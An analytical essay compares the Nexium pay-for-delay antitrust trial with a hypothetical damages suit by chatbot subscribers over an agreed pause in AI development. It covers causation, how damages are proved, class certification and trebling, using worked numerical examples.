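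The buyers could not easily argue that Ranbaxy itself would have launched sooner. In February 2009, because of quality problems at Ranbaxy's factory in Paonta Sahib, the FDA had stopped reviewing drug applications that relied on the factory's data. The buyers therefore argued that, without the payment, AstraZeneca would have agreed to an earlier launch date, and Ranbaxy would have made a deal that let Teva launch the drug.

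The plaintiffs' best evidence was the payment. In closing, their lawyer said it was worth about $690 million to Ranbaxy, or $300 million by one witness's estimate, and asked the jury to infer that AstraZeneca had bought extra time. In a memo that supported this inference, outside lawyers had predicted that Ranbaxy might accept "a relatively late entry date" in return for being the only generic seller, according to the trial judge's opinion in *In re Nexium (Esomeprazole) Antitrust Litigation* (Young, 2015).

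The buyers also had evidence that a generic could have been ready. In a February 2007 email, Teva estimated that it could launch in July 2008, and by 2009 it had passed two of the three parts of the FDA's review. Ranbaxy had launched a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor from the same troubled factory. But Cheryl Blume, the expert who was supposed to establish the but-for date, did badly under cross-examination. Young thought much of her testimony was "a priori rationalization", and he found no direct evidence that Ranbaxy and Teva had planned to work together.

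The defendants' witnesses said AstraZeneca had never been willing to accept an earlier date. The defendants also pointed out that May 2014 had passed without any generic winning FDA approval. Jones Day, which had represented Dr. Reddy's, calls this an "uncomfortable fact" for the buyers in *Jury Finds for Drug Manufacturers in First Post-Actavis "Reverse Payment" Trial* (2014). The fact is less damaging than it sounds, because a company whose licence starts in 2014 has little reason to be ready in 2012. The buyers had evidence that Teva slowed its application after it settled.

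The jury never heard two further estimates of the date. The economist Thomas McGuire used the stock market's reaction to the settlement to infer when a generic would have launched without a payment. Young excluded this estimate because share prices could not show whether Ranbaxy and Teva would have worked together. Another economist, Keith Leffler, would have testified that a settlement with no payment and a February 2012 launch made sense for both companies, but the buyers offered his testimony too late.

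The jury found that AstraZeneca had market power, that the payment was large and unjustified, and that the settlement was unreasonably anticompetitive. But it answered no when asked whether AstraZeneca would otherwise have agreed to a launch before May 27, 2014. *Jury Hands AstraZeneca Win In Nexium Pay-For-Delay Case* (Lipman, 2014) described this as a finding that the company would never have allowed an earlier generic. The First Circuit described it more narrowly, as a failure of proof by the buyers. Teva launched the first generic in February 2015.

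### One route to market or several

On appeal, the buyers argued that they should not have had to prove a particular sequence of events. They said generics "will get to market in some way", even if nobody can know exactly how.

Probability gives the argument some support. The route that went to the jury required an earlier date, a deal between Ranbaxy and Teva, and FDA approval for Teva. If each step had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole route had a 34% chance. But with four independent routes, each with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is 76%.

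The four routes the buyers proposed shared assumptions, however. Ranbaxy could have launched while the patent suit was pending, or Teva could have won its own suit, but both routes depended on the patents being invalid or not infringed, which the buyers had chosen not to litigate. A valid patent would have kept generics out lawfully, with or without a payment. The other two routes required AstraZeneca to agree to an earlier date, and the jury had rejected the claim that it would have done so. The First Circuit upheld the verdict in November 2016.

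Chatbot subscribers could make a better version of this argument, because AI developers train their models separately. If each of the four developers had an independent 50% chance of releasing a better model in the same period without the pause, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 94%. But delaying a better Gemini harms a Claude subscriber only if they would have switched to it or Anthropic would have responded by offering better terms.

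The First Circuit also explained that the verdict was not contradictory, because private plaintiffs seeking damages, unlike the government, must prove an injury as well as a violation. The government could therefore win an order against an AI pause on evidence that would not entitle subscribers to damages.

### How certain the proof must be

Courts are stricter about whether a plaintiff lost anything than about how much. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the owners of a Chicago cinema proved that distributors had conspired to give rival cinemas earlier access to films. The owners estimated their losses at about $116,000 by comparing their profits with a similar cinema's, and at about $126,000 by comparing them with their own profits from earlier years. The jury awarded $120,000. The Supreme Court accepted this as a reasonable estimate because the defendants' own conduct had made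 an exact figure impossible, though it would not have accepted guesswork.

The difference between injury and amount matters when a release was uncertain. Suppose a better model had a 40% chance of coming out, and going without it would have cost subscribers $120 million. An economist might put the expected loss at $48 million, but a jury that has to decide whether the release was more likely than not should award nothing. At a 60% chance, the economist's figure is $72 million, but the jury could award the full $120 million.

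A damages model must also match the legal claim. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers in the Philadelphia area offered four theories of how Comcast had raised prices, and the trial judge accepted only one. Their expert's estimate of $876 million covered all four. The Supreme Court held that the subscribers could not use the estimate to support a class action because it did not isolate the effect of the accepted theory.

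An expert who compared AI progress before and after September 2026 could easily make the same mistake, because the comparison would include delays unrelated to the agreement. The $120 million shortfall calculated from quality-adjusted prices assumes that all improvement stops, so it would not fit a claim that the developers only held back one finished model.

### Dating a model that nobody released

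The evidence about Teva came from a regulator's files as well as its own. For an AI model, nearly all the evidence would come from the developers:

- **Training records** show when a run started, how far it had got and whether it was going well.
- **Chip and data-centre contracts** show when the developer expected to have enough computing power to train a model and then serve it to customers.
- **Roadmaps and launch plans** show the date managers were aiming for.
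- **Safety test results** show whether the model was fit to release.
- **Past release gaps** show how long the developer usually takes to get a trained model to customers.

Documents from before the agreement are the most useful, because a developer that has agreed to wait may stop setting dates, just as Teva slowed its application. But even early plans can be too optimistic. In its email, Teva predicted a launch in July 2008, but in 2009 it still had to pass part of the FDA's review. An expert could compare a developer's old roadmaps with its actual releases and add the usual delay to the planned dates. A developer can also cancel a planned launch because of safety tests, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

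Past gaps between the end of training and release give a range of possible release dates. Suppose each of the four developers finished training a model a month before the example pause, and the gaps for their previous models were two to six months, typically three. With the typical gap, the models would have been released two months into the pause, and with the longest, five months in. If the developers instead released them as soon as the pause ended, subscribers would have lost four months' use in the first case and one month's in the second. At $2 a month for ten million subscribers, that is $80 million or $20 million.

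Drug cases are also easier because a generic has to be equivalent to the brand, so its quality is known, and earlier generics show roughly how far prices fall. A future model's quality is unknown. The model released after a pause gives some indication, but the developer may have improved it in the meantime. If the delay could be two to six months and the model's value $1 to $4 a month, the loss ranges from $20 million to $240 million. *Bigelow* allows some uncertainty of this kind if the figures come from evidence.

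On the other hand, AI developers need fewer parties to cooperate. Teva needed FDA approval and a deal with Ranbaxy, and it faced AstraZeneca's patents. A developer with a finished model can usually release it whenever it likes, so subscribers might find it easier than the Nexium buyers did to prove there was a delay.

### Months a developer would have waited anyway

A developer's own decision to wait would affect damages much as a valid patent does. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If a developer would, on its own, have held its model back for the first four of the six months, the agreement caused only the last two months of delay.

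In the example pause, suppose that each developer has 2.5 million subscribers and that each has a better model, worth $2 a month, which the pause delays by six months. The loss depends on who would have waited:

| Without the agreement | Loss | After trebling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody would have waited | $120 million | $360 million |
| One developer would have waited four months | $100 million | $300 million |
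| All four would have waited four months | $40 million | $120 million |
| All four would have waited six months | $0 | $0 |

The plaintiffs have useful evidence that the developers would not have waited. Their complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the employees were not speaking for their companies, and OpenAI interrupted its own training the following month.

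A developer that planned to pause alone for four months might also have ended the pause after two if a rival had released something better and its customers had begun to leave. The agreement removes that pressure, so an expert should not simply treat the planned length of a solo pause as the but-for delay.

### Which subscribers lost something

A class action also needs evidence that can prove injury across the class. Some patients in the Nexium class would have kept buying the brand even if a generic had been available, so the deal cost them nothing. The First Circuit still upheld the class in January 2015, suggesting that patients could individually confirm that they would have bought the generic.

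*Buist* is in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rules apply. The court's main decision is *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022), a case about price-fixing in canned tuna. Plaintiffs must show by a preponderance of the evidence that questions common to the class outweigh individual ones (Duffy, McGrath and Weisbuch, 2022, *9th Circ. Decision Sets New Framework For Class Certification*). The court refused to limit classes to those with only a trivial number of uninjured members (Goldberg, 2023, *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative, Inc. V. Bumble Bee Foods LLC*). It upheld the tuna class although defence experts suggested that up to 28% of the members had lost nothing (Barnes & Thornburg, *Individual inquiries about injury preclude class certification*). The US Supreme Court took up the question of uninjured members in another case but dismissed that case in June 2025 without answering it.

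A class can lose certification even with a lower percentage of uninjured members. A trial judge decertified a class of nearly 200 million Apple customers in which, by the class's own model, more than ten million members, about 5%, had no injury. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit to Affirm Decertification of Sprawling No-Injury Class* (2026) supports Apple in the appeal, which was pending in August 2026. Both cases depend on whether shared evidence can resolve the question of injury, so there is no fixed percentage of uninjured members that a class must stay under.

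The Ninth Circuit's *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare LLC* (2026) confirms that plaintiffs can win class certification before running their damages model, if the judge finds the model reliable and able to calculate damages for the whole class. But since January 2026, even unnamed members of a damages class have needed evidence of injury when a defendant seeks summary judgment before trial, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Class Member Standing in Healy v. Milliman* (2026).

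For the example pause, an average loss of $2 a month therefore doesn't show how many subscribers were injured. If every subscriber would have valued the better model at between $1 and $3 a month, everyone lost something. If two million would have valued it at $10 and the other eight million at nothing, the average is still $2 and the total still $120 million, but 80% of the class is uninjured. The plaintiffs could narrow the class to people who regularly used the most capable model, whom the developers' records would identify. Each of those two million subscribers would have lost $60 over six months, or $180 after trebling.

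A claim based on quality-adjusted price might avoid the problem, because it treats every subscriber as having paid too much for the same service. The defendants would reply that a subscriber who would never use the extra ability would not have paid less without the pause.

Heavy users complicate the class further. Anthropic's largest individual plans cost $100 and $200 a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. A 10% overcharge would cost a $200 subscriber $20 a month and a $20 subscriber $2. But if developers used chips freed by the pause to raise usage limits, some heavy users might gain more from the extra capacity than they lost from the missing model.

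Business customers more closely resemble the drug wholesalers in the Nexium case. A company that buys Claude by the token for its own app deals directly with Anthropic and has invoices to prove what it paid. The app's customers are more like the patients and insurers, who were further down the supply chain and sought damages under state antitrust laws. Large businesses may also prefer to sue separately, as several pharmacy chains did over Nexium.

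Free users, whom the proposed class in *Buist* leaves out, are more like patients who could not afford Nexium but might have bought a generic.

### Trebling and settlements

A court trebles only the damages that plaintiffs prove, so trebling would not have helped the Nexium buyers, who proved none. Trebling also magnifies the effect of any error in the but-for date. In the example pause, each extra month of delay adds $20 million to the loss and $60 million to the award.

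Courts triple the damages before subtracting settlements. Suppose subscribers prove a loss of $120 million after one of four developers has settled for $30 million. The other three owe $360 million minus $30 million, or $330 million. Subtracting the settlement before tripling would leave $270 million. The subscribers can collect the full $330 million from any one of the three, and that developer has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute.
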